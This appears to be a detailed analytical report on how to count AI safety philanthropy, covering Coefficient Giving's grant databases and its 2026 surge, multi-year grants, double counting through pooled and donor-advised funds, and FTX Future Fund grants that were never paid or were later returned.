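According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds has a database with the "vast majority" of the grants it has made. In rare cases, the funder withholds a grant because publishing it could endanger the recipient's safety or privacy, or make the work much less effective. It mentions sensitive political and legal environments as examples. This makes policy grants more likely to be withheld than interpretability grants, though the funder does not give a breakdown.

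"Vast majority" apparently refers to the number of grants, not their value. If a fund published 95 of its 100 grants, the five missing ones could still account for a large share of the money it gave. This matters much more in 2026 than before because individual grants have become so large.

Coefficient Giving usually publishes a database entry within a few months of making a grant, but it sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant first. It asks recipients, in its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, not to talk publicly about a grant until it has paid them. A grant decided late in the year may therefore not appear in the database until well into the next one.

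Payment can take a while because outside funding partners must formally approve the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, and unusual or complex grants take longer. Over 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have eventually received funding. This is good evidence that Coefficient Giving's commitments turn into payments, though the figure is again a share of grants, not of dollars.

The publishing rules have changed, which makes it harder to compare years. Under the rules in Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, staff decided for each grant whether to publish a page, and could withhold it if the recipient asked. Until mid-2025, most grants had a page with a short summary of the work. Newer entries have less text, so outsiders have less information for deciding which grants count as alignment research.

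Money from other donors is probably a bigger gap in the database than secrecy. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy warned that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work because it generally left out grants Open Philanthropy advised for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15 percent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed that year. The database was almost identical to Good Ventures' own, so comparing the two would not have revealed the missing grants.

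Adding 15 percent to the AI figures would not correct for this, because that percentage covers all causes. Much of it may come from the $104 million the funder raised in 2024 for a fund against lead poisoning. Coefficient Giving reported that other donors' money had more than doubled by 2025, to over $200 million, but the AI share is again unknown. It is unclear from the current publishing policy whether the new fund databases include this money.

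Copies of the database can contain additional errors. A user of *EA Grants Database*, an independent website, found no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's page for farm animal welfare listed newer ones. The site's developer fixed the problem, but anyone who had downloaded the data earlier could have mistaken a software fault for a pause in giving.

### Why the 2025 figures differ

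As in 2024, a difference in scope explains nearly all of the gap between the funder's own figures of $157 million and $351 million. Manifund's figure of $400 million is more surprising, because it counts only public grants but is $49 million higher than the funder's wider total. Undisclosed grants cannot explain this difference, since including them would raise Manifund's figure further.

Manifund added up two funds, one for AI and the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. The AI fund may include policy grants that the $351 million excludes, and the GCR fund can pay for work on risks besides AI. Either difference could plausibly account for the $49 million gap. Changes to the database also matter, since the $12 million fall that Manifund saw in one fund's 2025 total equals about a quarter of the gap.

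Berger's letter mentions more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, while Manifund found 226 public grants of every kind in the two funds. If each technical grant had its own entry in the database, fewer than 26 entries would be left for all the policy, security and field-building grants. Those entries would have to account for about $243 million, an average of more than $9 million each.

This seems very unlikely, since many field-building grants are small. Some technical grants were probably missing from the database or were combined with others in one entry. Coefficient Giving does group similar grants, as in the MATS entry for 2024. Grouping would not change the total, but missing grants would lower it, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from each.

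### The 2026 increase

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not "actually increase dramatically" that year. Berger hoped it would, but if he had to choose, he preferred to use his staff's limited time to help start new organisations rather than make larger grants to existing recipients. Larger grants would move money quickly. Helping to start organisations would take more work for each dollar at first, but could create recipients able to use much more money in 2027 and 2028.

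Six months later, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and field-building, at least 2.8 times the 2025 figure. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The $1 billion does not include biosecurity, which had received more than $150 million by September.

The September post gives two reasons for the urgency. The funder's staff had come to think transformative AI might arrive within a few years. They also expected new donors to enter the field and wanted organisations to have time to hire and plan before that money arrived.

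Staff time remained the main constraint, and the funder mostly worked around it by making larger grants and approving them faster. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Most of the grants over $20 million that the funder has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for AI safety.

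The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. It exceeds all the technical safety grants of 2025 combined. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. This suggests that the choice in Berger's letter was less stark than it looked, since this new organisation could take a very large sum almost immediately.

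The March warning was cautious and came less than three months into the year, so it doesn't count as a failed forecast. It still shows how little even the funder's chief executive could say about the year's total, since one month of grants, in August, was enough to change the outlook for the year. August was quite unrepresentative. If the year's total comes to exactly $1 billion, the other 11 months average $59 million, about a sixth of the August figure.

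### Spreading large grants over their terms

The funder's yearly totals count commitments, so we need to spread each grant over its term to see how much money is available for work in a given year.

Two of Coefficient Giving's big 2026 grants have stated terms: it recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch. It has also given FAR.AI $28.7 million over three years. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports more than $30 million in commitments for 2025. Coefficient Giving's grant is probably most of that amount, so adding FAR.AI's figure to the funder's total would count most of the money twice.

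Neither the funder nor Resolution has said how long the $160 million should last. Resolution is hiring quickly, thinks superintelligence might arrive in the next few years, and plans to raise larger sums once it has shown some success. This suggests a fairly short term, so the table below assumes three years. It also assumes that every grant starts mid-year and pays for an equal amount of work each month, and that Redwood's grant is exactly $70 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

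| Grant | Committed | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 28.7 in 2025 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Resolution | 160 in 2026 | 0 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| Redwood Research | 70 in 2026 | 0 | 17.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Epoch | 68 in 2026 | 0 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
| Total, spread over terms | | 4.8 | 65.1 | 120.6 | 98.3 | 38.0 |
| Total, as committed | | 28.7 | 298.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

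On the commitment basis, these grants peak at $298 million in 2026 and then fall to zero. Spread over their terms, they provide $65 million in 2026 and peak in 2027. The $65 million assumes that Resolution's grant lasts three years; it would be $78 million if the grant lasted two years and $58 million if it lasted four. The assumed length of Resolution's grant therefore changes the 2026 figure much less than spreading the grants does.

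Resolution's actual spending will be less even. New organisations usually spend slowly at first, which would push more of the money into later years. But Resolution plans to buy a lot of computing power, which could bring some spending forward.

Resolution may also never receive $52 million of its grant, because that part depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. Counting only the firm base of $108 million would lower the figure in Resolution's row by about a third. Depending on the grant's terms, the accounting rules for conditional grants could also keep the $52 million out of the first year's tax return, even though the announced total includes it. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, so some of the money could appear again in their accounts.

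Different ways of counting a multi-year grant may also explain an apparent conflict over Redwood. A headline in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood as running on a $36 million grant, about half the funder's figure of "more than $70 million". Two years at $36 million would total $72 million, so the headline may give the amount for one year.

Other multi-year grants would need the same treatment, including BlueDot Impact's from 2025. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists another, a three-year, $10 million grant made to RAND in September 2025 for evaluating AI systems. The funder has not published the terms of all its grants, so outsiders cannot do the full calculation.

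A rough version is still useful. Suppose that every grant in the funder's wider totals lasted two years from the middle of the year in which the funder made it. The money available in 2026 would then be a quarter of the 2026 commitments, half of the 2025 commitments and a quarter of the 2024 commitments:

(0.25 × 1,000) + (0.5 × 351) + (0.25 × 168) = 467.5

On these assumptions, recipients would have about $468 million for work in 2026, less than half of the $1 billion headline figure. In 2027 they would have about $588 million from existing grants alone.

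## Grants that pass through other funds: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and donor-advised funds

Some of Coefficient Giving's grants go to other grantmakers, which then give the money away, so adding up both funders' grants counts that money twice. The clearest case in AI safety is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which started in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds connected with the effective altruism movement. LTFF mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects, and its median AI safety grant was about $25,000. In 2022, it got about 40 percent of its money from Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's old name), about 50 percent from direct donations and the rest from other institutions.

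### One dollar through the Long-Term Future Fund

Suppose Moskovitz gives a dollar to the Good Ventures Foundation. The foundation follows Open Philanthropy's recommendation and pays it to Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds. The managers of the LTFF, one of those funds, grant it to an independent researcher, who spends it on rent while studying interpretability.

By then the same dollar has been recorded five times, although it has paid for only one dollar of research. It appears as a contribution to the foundation, as a grant on the foundation's tax return and in Open Philanthropy's database, as income in Effective Ventures' accounts, and as a grant on the LTFF's list.

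The table shows how this changes a total if the LTFF makes $1 million of grants and gets its money from each source in the same proportion as in 2022.

| What someone adds up | Total |
|---|---|
| The LTFF's grants | $1.0 million |
| The same, plus Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF | $1.4 million |
| The same, plus other institutions' grants to the LTFF | $1.5 million |
| The same, plus individuals' donations to the LTFF | $2.0 million |

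The correct total is $1 million.

In 2023 the LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and made $6.67 million of grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $692,000 for the LTFF that year. Adding the three figures gives about $10.5 million, which is 57 percent too high because it counts both the money entering the LTFF and the grants leaving it. The excess of about $3.8 million is small compared with the roughly $80 million that the three funders together gave to AI safety in 2023.

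Only about two-thirds of the LTFF's grants that year were for AI safety, so the better way to avoid double counting is to subtract grants to the LTFF from the other funders' totals and then add the LTFF's own AI grants. Leaving out the LTFF's grants instead would count money for pandemic work as AI money and miss what individual donors gave to the fund.

The 40 percent figure is not reliable for other years because Open Philanthropy changed how it funded the LTFF. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, Open Philanthropy had been supplying a substantial share of the LTFF's budget and covering its operations. It then switched to matching, giving $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. A later note on the same page says donors had used up the match by 21 December 2023. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied two-thirds of the money raised through the match. Its earlier payments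 for operations covered running costs and never became LTFF grants, so subtracting them as double counts would remove real spending.

### Why the correction is inexact

The Good Ventures Foundation's return for July 2022 to June 2023 lists four joint payments to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. They range from $650,000 to $2.07 million and total $5.87 million. The return doesn't show how much of this went to the Infrastructure Fund, which mainly supports effective altruism groups and community projects. It also lists $4.93 million for the Infrastructure Fund alone.

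The LTFF's share of the joint lines could be anything up to $5.87 million. An even split would give it $2.9 million, close to the $3.1 million reported for 2023. But the two periods overlap by only six months, so the similarity is weak evidence for an even split.

The right correction also depends on what the original total included. None of the four lines mentions AI, so a tally of grants whose stated purpose is AI work already excludes them. Adding the LTFF's AI grants to that tally would not double-count any money, and subtracting $2.9 million from it would make it too low.

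Money will soon pass through more funds. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces the LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. According to *Closing the LTFF*, by one of the LTFF's managers, about a quarter of the LTFF's remaining balance will go to the new fund. Most of the rest will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders pool their grantmaking. Lightcone Commons expects to pay out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, from funders including Moskovitz, the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and several anonymous donors.

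A dollar from Moskovitz could therefore appear in the grants of Good Ventures, the LTFF and Lightcone Commons before anyone uses it for research, while other dollars from him reach the same project directly. When several funders want to support a project, Lightcone Commons splits the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The platform normally charges fees of 5 percent, so its grants will total slightly less than the money it receives, but it waived the fees for the LTFF's money.

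### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund." It organises applications and evaluations, and donors then make the grants. Tallinn has supplied most of the money, though not always directly. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. The charity has since received SFF grants itself and passed other SFF grants on to projects without their own legal status.

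In 2025, twelve evaluators advised on SFF's main grant round. They specified how valuable each additional dollar to an applicant would be, which usually falls as the applicant gets more. Tallinn made similar judgements about how much of his money to allocate on each evaluator's advice. Software used these judgements to simulate many ways of dividing the money. The evaluators then discussed the results and revised their inputs, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

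This process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others are not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, got $1.56 million from one group of three evaluators and only $46,000 from the main group of six.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million, made up as follows.

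| Status when SFF announced the results | Amount |
|---|---|
| Already paid as early "speculation grants" | $6.15 million |
| Recommended without a matching condition, not yet paid | $18.47 million |
| Payable only if the recipient raises money elsewhere | $9.71 million |

SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million, because some early grants had been larger than the final recommendations. That figure assumes every recipient meets its matching target. If none did, the total would be about $25.2 million.

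Some of the targets were high. The Centre for the Governance of AI had to raise about $2.8 million from other donors to receive its full $696,000, because the pledge added 25 cents to each outside dollar. Recipients had until 2026 to raise the money for most of these pledges, so a good part of the "2025" round belongs to 2026 on a cash basis.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says that Tallinn might not make some grants, even those recommended unconditionally, if the logistics prove too difficult.

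### SFF's lists and Tallinn's own total

In a post on his 2024 giving, Jaan Tallinn (2025) reported $51 million of "endpoint grants," plus $2 million for administration and software. "Endpoint" suggests that he counts money when it reaches the organisation that will use it, which would avoid most double counting.

SFF's published grants for 2024 add up to less. The table counts only the lines where Tallinn is listed as the source and excludes his co-funders' shares.

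| 2024 grants | Tallinn's share |
|---|---|
| Main round | $19.9 million |
| Initiative Committee, which makes grants without applications | $16.6 million |
| Round for safeguards built into AI chips | $2.7 million |
| Total from SFF's lists | $39.2 million |
| Tallinn's own total | $51 million |

The main round accounts for less than half of Tallinn's giving, and all three lists together leave almost $12 million unexplained. He also gives outside SFF, and his total may include 2024 payments for awards from earlier rounds. Timing probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because he seems to assign slow payments to the year of the original grant. His total for early 2025 excludes the 2024 grants "that were slow to disburse."

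Jaan Tallinn's pledges are a poor substitute for either figure. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* covers 2020 to 2024. For 2024 the minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, or $42 million, and he gave $9 million more than that. In April 2025 he said he had pledged at least $10 million to that year's SFF round, which eventually recommended more than three times that amount.

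Of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round, about $29.5 million, or 86 percent, went to work on AI. The rest included $3 million for biosecurity and biotechnology, and smaller sums for forecasting and longevity. Much of the AI money was for policy, law and journalism. Only about $4.3 million went to groups and individuals who mainly do technical research, such as FAR.AI, METR and Timaeus. The total is $8.7 million if it includes five organisations that combine research with training or advocacy, among them MIRI and Palisade Research.

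The 2024 grants are harder to sort because some recipients work on several risks. By a cautious count, roughly $33 million across the three lists was for AI. If all of the unexplained $12 million was also for AI, Tallinn's AI giving that year would be about $45 million.

### When SFF's money is not Tallinn's

Tallinn was the only donor in some rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), including the main round in 2025. Other donors contributed to several rounds, and their share became very large in 2026, when SFF expected to distribute $63.64 million from its main round. The individual grants add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including matching pledges, and $29 million from Moskovitz.

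The list names Moskovitz personally. If the money came through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving included it in its own 2026 total, adding SFF's full total would count $29 million twice. If he gave it separately, leaving it out would understate his giving by that much. Until the tax returns appear, it seems best to show the $29 million on its own line.

The Future of Life Institute also paid about $1.5 million of the grants in SFF's second round of 2023. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists a total of $21.29 million for that round, including $9.62 million organised by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose largest funder was also Tallinn. A table with separate rows for SFF and Lightspeed would therefore count the $9.62 million twice unless SFF's row showed only $11.67 million.

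Some organisations received recommendations from both programmes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund credits the overlapping money to Lightspeed in its figures for recommendations, but to itself or its sister company in its figures for expected payments.

### Money moved and money granted

Donors advised by Longview Philanthropy often pay recipients directly, though Longview also runs a few funds. If a donor gives $5 million to a laboratory on Longview's advice, Longview can fairly count it as money it has moved, even though the payment never passes through its accounts. The same $5 million may also appear on the tax return of the donor's foundation. The roughly $60 million that Longview directed to AI safety in 2025 is good evidence of its influence, but some of it may already be in other funders' totals.

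Grants to Longview are less likely to be double counts. SFF has recommended three, totalling $1.37 million, all for general support, which probably pays at least in part for staff and other running costs. Good Ventures' $769,680 for Longview's "collaborative AI policy work" could have paid for either staff or grants.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors. It had raised about $30 million over three years by 2026, but it has not reported how much it has given away. An estimate of $10 million a year is therefore an average of the money it raised. The fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and these may also appear in Manifund's total.

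Manifund lets donors support projects directly and also gives some people, called regrantors, a budget to spend on projects they choose. One donor's list, *My 2025 donations so far* (2025), totals about $460,000, of which $100,000 was Manifund's money. The donor says so clearly, but a database that recorded only the total could count the $100,000 twice, under both the donor and Manifund.

Manifund's *Trace* database combines donation records from about two dozen sources, including SFF's grants and Tallinn's own list, which must overlap heavily. It also uses tax returns and recipients' own disclosures, so a single gift could appear twice, once from the funder's records and once from the recipient's. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and some of the totals are Manifund's guesses for funders that don't report their grants. The database is useful for finding a grant, but I would not add up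 its entries without checking for duplicates.

Companies' money can also pass through pooled funds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. Adding the fund to a total that already includes everything its supporters gave would count the $10 million twice.

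### What donor-advised funds hide

SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and sometimes pays grants through other charities' donor-advised funds. The charity that holds a donor-advised fund, called the sponsoring charity, legally owns the money and makes the payments. Its tax return lists the larger recipients but not which donor recommended each grant.

SFF's published recommendations show details that the tax records leave out. Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc* reproduces a list of grants from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, with every grant dated 2025 and given the same purpose, "fund charitable activities." Several amounts exactly match SFF's 2024 awards minus the speculation grants SFF had already paid.

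| Recipient or project | SFF award | Paid early | Remainder | Founders Pledge grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $50,000 | $1,096,000 | $1,096,000 |
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $55,000 | $584,000 | $584,000 |
| Safe AI Forum | $580,000 | $40,000 | $540,000 | $540,000 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund, through Effective Ventures | $530,000 | $20,000 | $510,000 | $510,000 |
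| Two projects at the Hack Foundation | $287,000 | $30,000 | $257,000 | $257,000 |
| METR | $204,000 | $20,000 | $184,000 | $184,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | $197,000 | $50,000 | $147,000 | $147,000 |

Eight other grants match either the full SFF award or the remainder, which brings the total to $5.4 million. So many exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Tallinn almost certainly supplied this money, although the list doesn't name him.

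An outsider who hadn't seen SFF's list would probably treat Founders Pledge as a significant AI safety funder in its own right. Someone using both lists could easily count the $5.4 million twice. The $510,000 line is especially misleading. The money was for another AI safety fund, which would then make its own grants, but the line shows a payment to Effective Ventures for general charitable activities.

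Most donors don't publish a list like SFF's, so outsiders cannot trace their grants in this way. US law sets no deadline for paying out money held in a donor-advised fund. If an AI company employee put shares into one and left the money there for ten years, outsiders would see it only as a small part of the sponsoring charity's total assets.

Transfers between sponsoring charities create another double count. If a donor moved $1 million from an account at one charity to an account at another, then recommended granting all of it to a laboratory, the two charities' returns would show $2 million in grants, but the laboratory would have received only $1 million. A reader usually cannot tell whether the first transfer was for AI safety, because the second charity may hold accounts for donors with many interests.

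### A practical rule for removing double counts

The money available for work can be estimated by counting each grant when it reaches the person or organisation that will do the work. This involves listing the funders' grants, removing those made to another listed funder for regranting, and adding up the rest. The total includes only an adviser's own funds, unless its donors are missing from the list. Figures for a donor-advised fund can come from either the donor's published recommendations or the sponsoring charity's return, but not both.

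Crediting money to its original donor, rather than to the fund that passed it on, shows who supplies it. For the LTFF in 2023, this would attribute $3.1 million to Open Philanthropy, $0.7 million to SFF's donors and $2.9 million to everyone else. This split assumes the LTFF spent only money it received that year, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

The rule works badly when a fund holds money for a long time. If Good Ventures paid the LTFF in 2023 and the LTFF passed the money on in 2026, deleting the first grant would move the money from the 2023 total to the 2026 total. This is fine for measuring when research gets funded, but it would understate how much Good Ventures gave in 2023.

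Some organisations, such as Resolution and BlueDot Impact, make some grants alongside their own work. For these, a sensible approach is to subtract only the amount that the recipient passes on, if it publishes that figure. Subtracting the whole grant to either would remove far too much.

Double counting is hardest to rule out when donors are anonymous. Several anonymous donors are helping to pay for Lightcone Commons' first round. Any of them could also be a Longview client whose giving is already in Longview's total, and nobody outside those organisations can check.

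## Grants announced and then lost: the FTX Future Fund in 2022

Some grants on funders' lists never reach the recipient, and recipients later have to return others. The clearest case in AI safety is the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. It opened in late February 2022 and stopped in November, when FTX filed for bankruptcy. A US jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

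The fund's purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and AI was only one of its interests. In March 2022 FTX planned to give $1 billion through it at $100 million a year, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). By mid-June, less than four months later, the fund's staff had exceeded the yearly figure, making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022).

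| How the fund found the award | All awards | Total | AI awards | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All routes, as the fund rounded them | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The fund gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Its staff checked the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The open call lasted three weeks and drew over 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4 percent.

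These totals are commitments, and some of the awards were investments in companies. By September the fund had pledged more than $160 million, according to Coinlive's *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations*, citing the fund's website.

### A database that survives in copies

The fund's team resigned on 11 November 2022, the day of the bankruptcy filing, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). The public grant database was offline by 21 December, when Smith (2022) posted *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* to ask other forum users where to find it. The Internet Archive had kept copies of the grant pages from late October and early November. One user added up the awards and got $132,745,920. That figure is suspicious because it almost exactly matches the fund's total for June, and the fund had announced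 much more by September.

An earlier copy, *ftx grants*, preserves 112 awards from July 2022, totaling $91.3 million. The public list was therefore missing more than half of the awards that the fund had reported a month earlier, and 31 percent of the money. Every entry is dated 27 July, so the copy can't show how giving changed from month to month.

By a fairly generous count, 33 of the 112 entries in the copy are for AI safety research, training or outreach. They total $12.7 million, compared with the fund's own AI total of $20 million. The open-call entries come to $5.2 million, close to the fund's figure for them. But the copy is missing about a third of the regrantors' AI money and the only AI award made by the fund's staff, worth about $5 million. That award may have gone to the Center for AI Safety, which received a large sum from FTX but does not appear in the copy.

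### The $32 million estimate

The grant seekers' guide cited earlier for its counts of Open Philanthropy's giving also puts the FTX Future Fund's AI safety grants at about $32 million between February and August 2022, based on the grant database. The largest grant named in the guide is $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit that was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The next largest is $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine and colleagues at Cornell University to work on alignment theory.

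The July copy adds $800,000 for Anca Dragan's project on learning human values and $600,000 for Sergey Levine's project on the risk of deception and persuasion by language models, both at the University of California, Berkeley. A summer programme for students of machine learning safety could receive up to $490,000. Ought's grant makes up almost a sixth of the $32 million, but it might not belong in a strict count of alignment research. The fund argued that Elicit would help researchers learn to supervise AI systems through the steps of their reasoning.

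The estimator left out awards made after 1 August because recipients had to return many payments made after 11 August. 11 August is three months before the bankruptcy filing, and US law makes it easier to recover certain payments made in the 90 days before a filing. But the law also lets a bankrupt company's estate pursue fraudulent transfers from the previous two years, so every payment the fund made was potentially at risk. The cut-off also uses the date of the award rather than the date of payment, so the estimate could include an award from June that was paid in September or not at all.

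The $32 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the fund announced for AI safety by August, but it is probably more than recipients got. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, which summarises New York Times reporting, reports that FTX had given or promised a much larger sum, more than $530 million, to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in the AI company Anthropic.

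### Unpaid, refused and returned

Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cites a person familiar with the fund who said about $90 million of its promised grants would never be paid. If the fund had promised $160 million, it paid 44 percent. If the $160 million excluded roughly $30 million of regrants, as seems possible, it paid 53 percent. A fair guess is that the fund paid about half of what it promised, but this rests on one anonymous source and covers all causes, not just AI alignment.

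Some of the grants went unpaid because the recipients had refused them. MITRE, a US research organisation, declined $485,000 for work on bioweapons and asked the fund to remove the grant from its website. The July copy of the site still lists it. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million.

Court records and recipients' own statements give firmer figures for a few organisations.

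| Recipient | Received in 2022 | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, US and UK | $26.8 million | Paid an equal amount to the estate |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | Unclear |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million | Nearly all spent before the collapse; the estate sued in May 2024 |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Returned by 2024, minus costs |

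Effective Ventures was the legal home of several effective altruism projects. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported on 14 November 2023 that FTX had asked the bankruptcy court to approve a settlement with Effective Ventures' US charity. Its British charity also settled. The two charities paid a total of $26,786,503, which was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*.

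Little of this was AI safety money. A reader of the court filing, replying to a post by Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, said most of the US charity's share was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. About $750,000 was for the Long-Term Future Fund.

The settlement could also distort later years' figures. Effective Ventures paid with money it had received from FTX and money that other donors had agreed to let it use. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. If any funder made a new grant to fund the settlement, its database would show an increase in giving, even though the money would have gone to FTX's creditors and not to new work.

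The Center for AI Safety matters more for AI totals because it received at least $6.5 million in 2022, about a fifth of the $32 million estimate. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that figure and that FTX asked the court in October 2023 for a subpoena to get information about the payments. It is unclear how much of the money the center kept.

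The Alignment Research Center (ARC) decided to return the $1.25 million it had received from FTX. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, that ARC had not spent most of it, and that other supporters could fill the gap. ARC set the money aside, and a 2024 update confirms that it returned the $1.25 million minus legal and administrative expenses.

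Lightcone could not do the same. It had spent the money mainly on shared offices and two online forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Habryka says that Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, and that the estate refused. The estate sued Lightcone and its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality, on 13 May 2024, according to the Delaware Bankruptcy Court docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The complaint covers payments from 3 March to 3 October 2022, so some were made well before the estimator's August cut-off. It also includes a $1 million deposit for a property purchase, which Habryka says Lightcone never owned.

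The July copy lists $2 million for Lightcone, half of what it received. The list therefore has entries that are too low as well as entries that are too high, and halving them all would not correct it.

Many small grantees probably kept their money. According to court papers on the Effective Ventures settlement, it would have been uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients of Effective Ventures' regrants. FTX may well have decided for the same reason not to pursue individual researchers who received $30,000 or $50,000 directly from the fund, although it had threatened to go to court for money that recipients did not return voluntarily.

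### 2022 under three rules

A yearly total for the field could count the awards the fund announced, the cash recipients received, or the cash they could keep. Comparing these requires figures for other funders. An early version of the grant seekers' guide listed totals of about $91 million for 2021 and $119 million for 2022. If the 2022 total includes the $32 million, other funders gave about $87 million that year. For 2023, the table uses the roughly $80 million from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

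The table assumes that recipients received half of the $32 million, including the payments to the Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety. One "kept" row assumes that the Center for AI Safety eventually returned its $6.5 million, and the other assumes that it did not. Both ignore the small costs that the Alignment Research Center subtracted.

| Rule | From the Future Fund | Field total, 2022 | Growth, 2021 to 2022 | Change, 2022 to 2023 |
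|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awards announced | $32 million | $119 million | +31% | −33% |
| Cash received | $16 million | $103 million | +13% | −22% |
| Cash kept, if only the Alignment Research Center returned money | $15 million | $101 million | +12% | −21% |
| Cash kept, if the Center for AI Safety did too | $8 million | $95 million | +5% | −16% |

Based on the announced figures, funding grew by almost a third and then lost all of that growth. If we count only the money that recipients kept, the growth could have been only 5 percent. Without the Future Fund, funding fell by about 4 percent in 2022 and 8 percent in 2023. Much of the announced growth was never paid out, but the collapse still hurt organisations that had hired people or signed leases relying on an award.

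The differences between the rows are more reliable than the levels. The totals for 2021 and 2022 include large gifts from individuals, while the 2023 figure covers only three funders, so every row probably exaggerates the fall in 2023. The fund could also have paid out well over half of its AI grant money, because many of its AI grants were small and covered only a few months of work, so they had no later instalments to lose.

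Cash received is the best guide to how much work the fund made possible in 2022, because an organisation that had already spent its grant had done the work even if it later had to repay the money. Cash kept is better for working out who ultimately paid for the research, but the figure for 2022 can change years later. Someone calculating it in December 2022 would have subtracted almost nothing, since the Alignment Research Center and Effective Ventures had not yet paid the estate.

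Tax returns do not solve this problem. A recipient that booked a grant in 2022 and returned it in 2024 would normally show income in one year and a cost or liability in another, so a chart of contributions received would still include the original grant.

### Pledges backed by volatile assets

The $1 billion plan depended on Bankman-Fried's wealth, which was mostly tied to FTX. *Fortune* reported that this wealth had fallen by nearly 94 percent by the time the fund's team resigned. *Why didn't the FTX Foundation secure its bag?* argues that the foundation should have obtained its own assets earlier and sold them. It acknowledges that FTX might have had little to donate besides its shares and its digital token, FTT, which were hard to sell in large amounts, but suggests that shares could have been sold to private investors in 2021.

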